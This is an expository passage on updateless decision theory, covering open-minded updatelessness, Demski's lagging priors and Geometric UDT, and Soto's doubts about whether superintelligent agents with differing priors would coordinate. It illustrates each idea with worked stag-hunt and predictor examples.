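Open-minded updatelessness allows an agent to change its prior without updating in the usual way. Macé and colleagues consider agents that have never thought of some relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of one, it asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility then. It then follows the policy that is best under this revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

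Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and has therefore settled on driving straight. She sees the predictor drive straight, realizes it may be crazy, and decides that she should have given that possibility a 50% probability from the start. Under the revised prior, driving straight is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. Unlike the Alice who gave crazy predictors 5%, she has revised her prior because it omitted a possibility, not because of how likely the observation was.

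A normal predictor can take advantage of this by driving straight on purpose, so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer following that policy, because an agent that ignores every new possibility is stuck with whatever it happened to think of first.

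Open-mindedness could lead some hunters to agree. Suppose the hunter with the 0.6 prior had not considered that the herd might have crossed the river, and lowers its prior to 0.4 after considering this. Both hunters then hunt hare and each get 3. But open-mindedness leads to agreement only if the hunters also use the same principles for setting priors, and Macé and colleagues don't specify those principles. They hope that agents could revise their priors on discovering better principles, but say it isn't clear that any exist.

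### Learning without updating fully

Demski defended open-minded updatelessness in a 2024 essay, arguing that a strictly updateless agent may never learn. In his example, a predictor offers counterfactual mugging every week, always about the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays $100 a week forever for the sake of an outcome it has long known did not happen. If the predictor used a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent would be paying for the sake of a mathematical impossibility.

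A prior broad enough to learn from will also contain strange possibilities. Demski imagines an agent with a 50% prior that it is in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on Earth. When the agent finds itself on Earth, it still refuses counterfactual mugging because of the lizards. An updating agent would disregard them as soon as it saw that it was on Earth.

Demski suggests that an agent should use a prior that lags behind its evidence. At any time, it chooses as an updateless agent would, but with the beliefs it would have held after updating on everything it had seen up to some earlier point, which keeps moving forward. For hunters with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, three good signals from the ford would eventually raise these lagging priors to about 0.998 and 0.88. Both hunters would then favour stag, even where a strictly updateless agent's original prior would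 keep it from doing so.

The usual objection to updating is that an agent that expects to update will want to commit now to not doing so. Demski replied that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would want to keep using UDT either. A commenter thought that it probably wouldn't, because a choice made now and a choice made later may correlate with the choices of different agents. A person's decision about how to program a machine probably resembles other people's decisions, while the machine's decision a thousand years later probably resembles those of other machines. Demski accepted that a proof would have to assume there is no such difference.

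Soto objected that no one can tell in advance which updates are safe. In any single decision, an agent's choice either depends on a piece of information or does not, so the agent gets the benefit of either learning or commitment. Demski answered that an agent facing many such decisions can pay in some and refuse in others. He calculated that an agent with $500 and five offers about one coin should pay twice to maximize the product of its final wealth under the coin's two outcomes. It would have $300 under one outcome and $20,500 under the other.

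*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, turns this into a method. The agent divides its prior into separate hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain, with updating as usual as the fallback if they fail to agree. It chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, as in John Nash's bargaining solution. This policy is still the best one under some prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior, in contrast to the agent's "honest" one.

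In Demski's example, an AI system must find out whether people value puppies or rainbows, and it starts out considering the two equally likely. Each puppy-filled world is worth 90 if people value puppies, and each rainbow-filled world is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Suppose that, whichever they value, people care as much about what the system makes in the world where they value the other as about what it makes in their own. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 on average, while finding out what people value and making that is worth 95. A system using UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Geometric UDT requires the puppy hypothesis to do at least as well as it would under updating, so the system makes what people want.

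The same method would also work for two hunters with different priors. With the 55% signal, if both hunt hare when they can't agree, the product of their gains is largest when the first hunter gives the second about 1 unit of the stag.

The method has gaps, some of which Demski points out. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product can never rise above zero and the method gives no guidance even when all the other hypotheses could gain. A commenter pointed out that two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the rule needs an explicit ban on policies that make parties worse off. Another commenter thought UDT was right about the rainbows, since by the stated values it doesn't matter which world the system is in. Demski replied that the values are really one or the other, and that an agent can know that a policy is better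 by its true values without knowing what they are.

### Whether most priors lead to the same place

Capable agents might still coordinate despite starting from different priors. Soto attributes to Yudkowsky the view that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to find outcomes where no one could do better without someone else doing worse. Soto accepts that agents will coordinate if each begins with enough confidence that the others will do their part. He also thinks most deliberation is probably safe, so many agents could reason their way towards coordination. But he thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent agents would coordinate easily from the start and share a single, high degree of updatelessness.

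His main reason is that each agent has to judge by its own prior how much to learn before committing itself. He also argues, more roughly, that greater intelligence helps with problems of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not necessarily with beating a copy of oneself. Bargaining is more like playing against a copy, since agents that get better at cooperating also get better at taking a larger share. The ability to cooperate might improve faster than the ability to take a larger share, but Soto regards that as a further assumption.

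Which kinds of agent survive could also matter. Soto compares a strictly updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on one estimate. It does very well if its prior is right and very badly if not. Agents that update might therefore last longer, but they might also lose most of their resources to opponents who exploit them. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

No result could cover every prior, because some priors, like that of the hunter who misreads the tracks, lead away from the truth however much evidence arrives. A useful theorem would instead identify a broad class of priors and games in which agents settle on matching policies, as the herd example does for priors between 0.2 and 0.8. Demski lists the related open problem of finding a prior that is rich enough to learn from and still allows a UDT agent to learn. Soto mentions unpublished results, by a researcher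 who writes as Diffractor, that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run, provided there isn't too much information that is harmful to learn.

Researchers would then need to check the proviso against agents' actual priors. An experimenter could train the two agents in each pair separately, let each fix a policy for a stag hunt with a disputed share, and count how often the policies match. If most pairs matched after seeing the same evidence, Soto's trade-off would still hold in principle but would rarely stop agents from hunting the stag together. If pairs matched only when their designers had agreed on a prior, Clifton's prior selection problem would need to be solved first.
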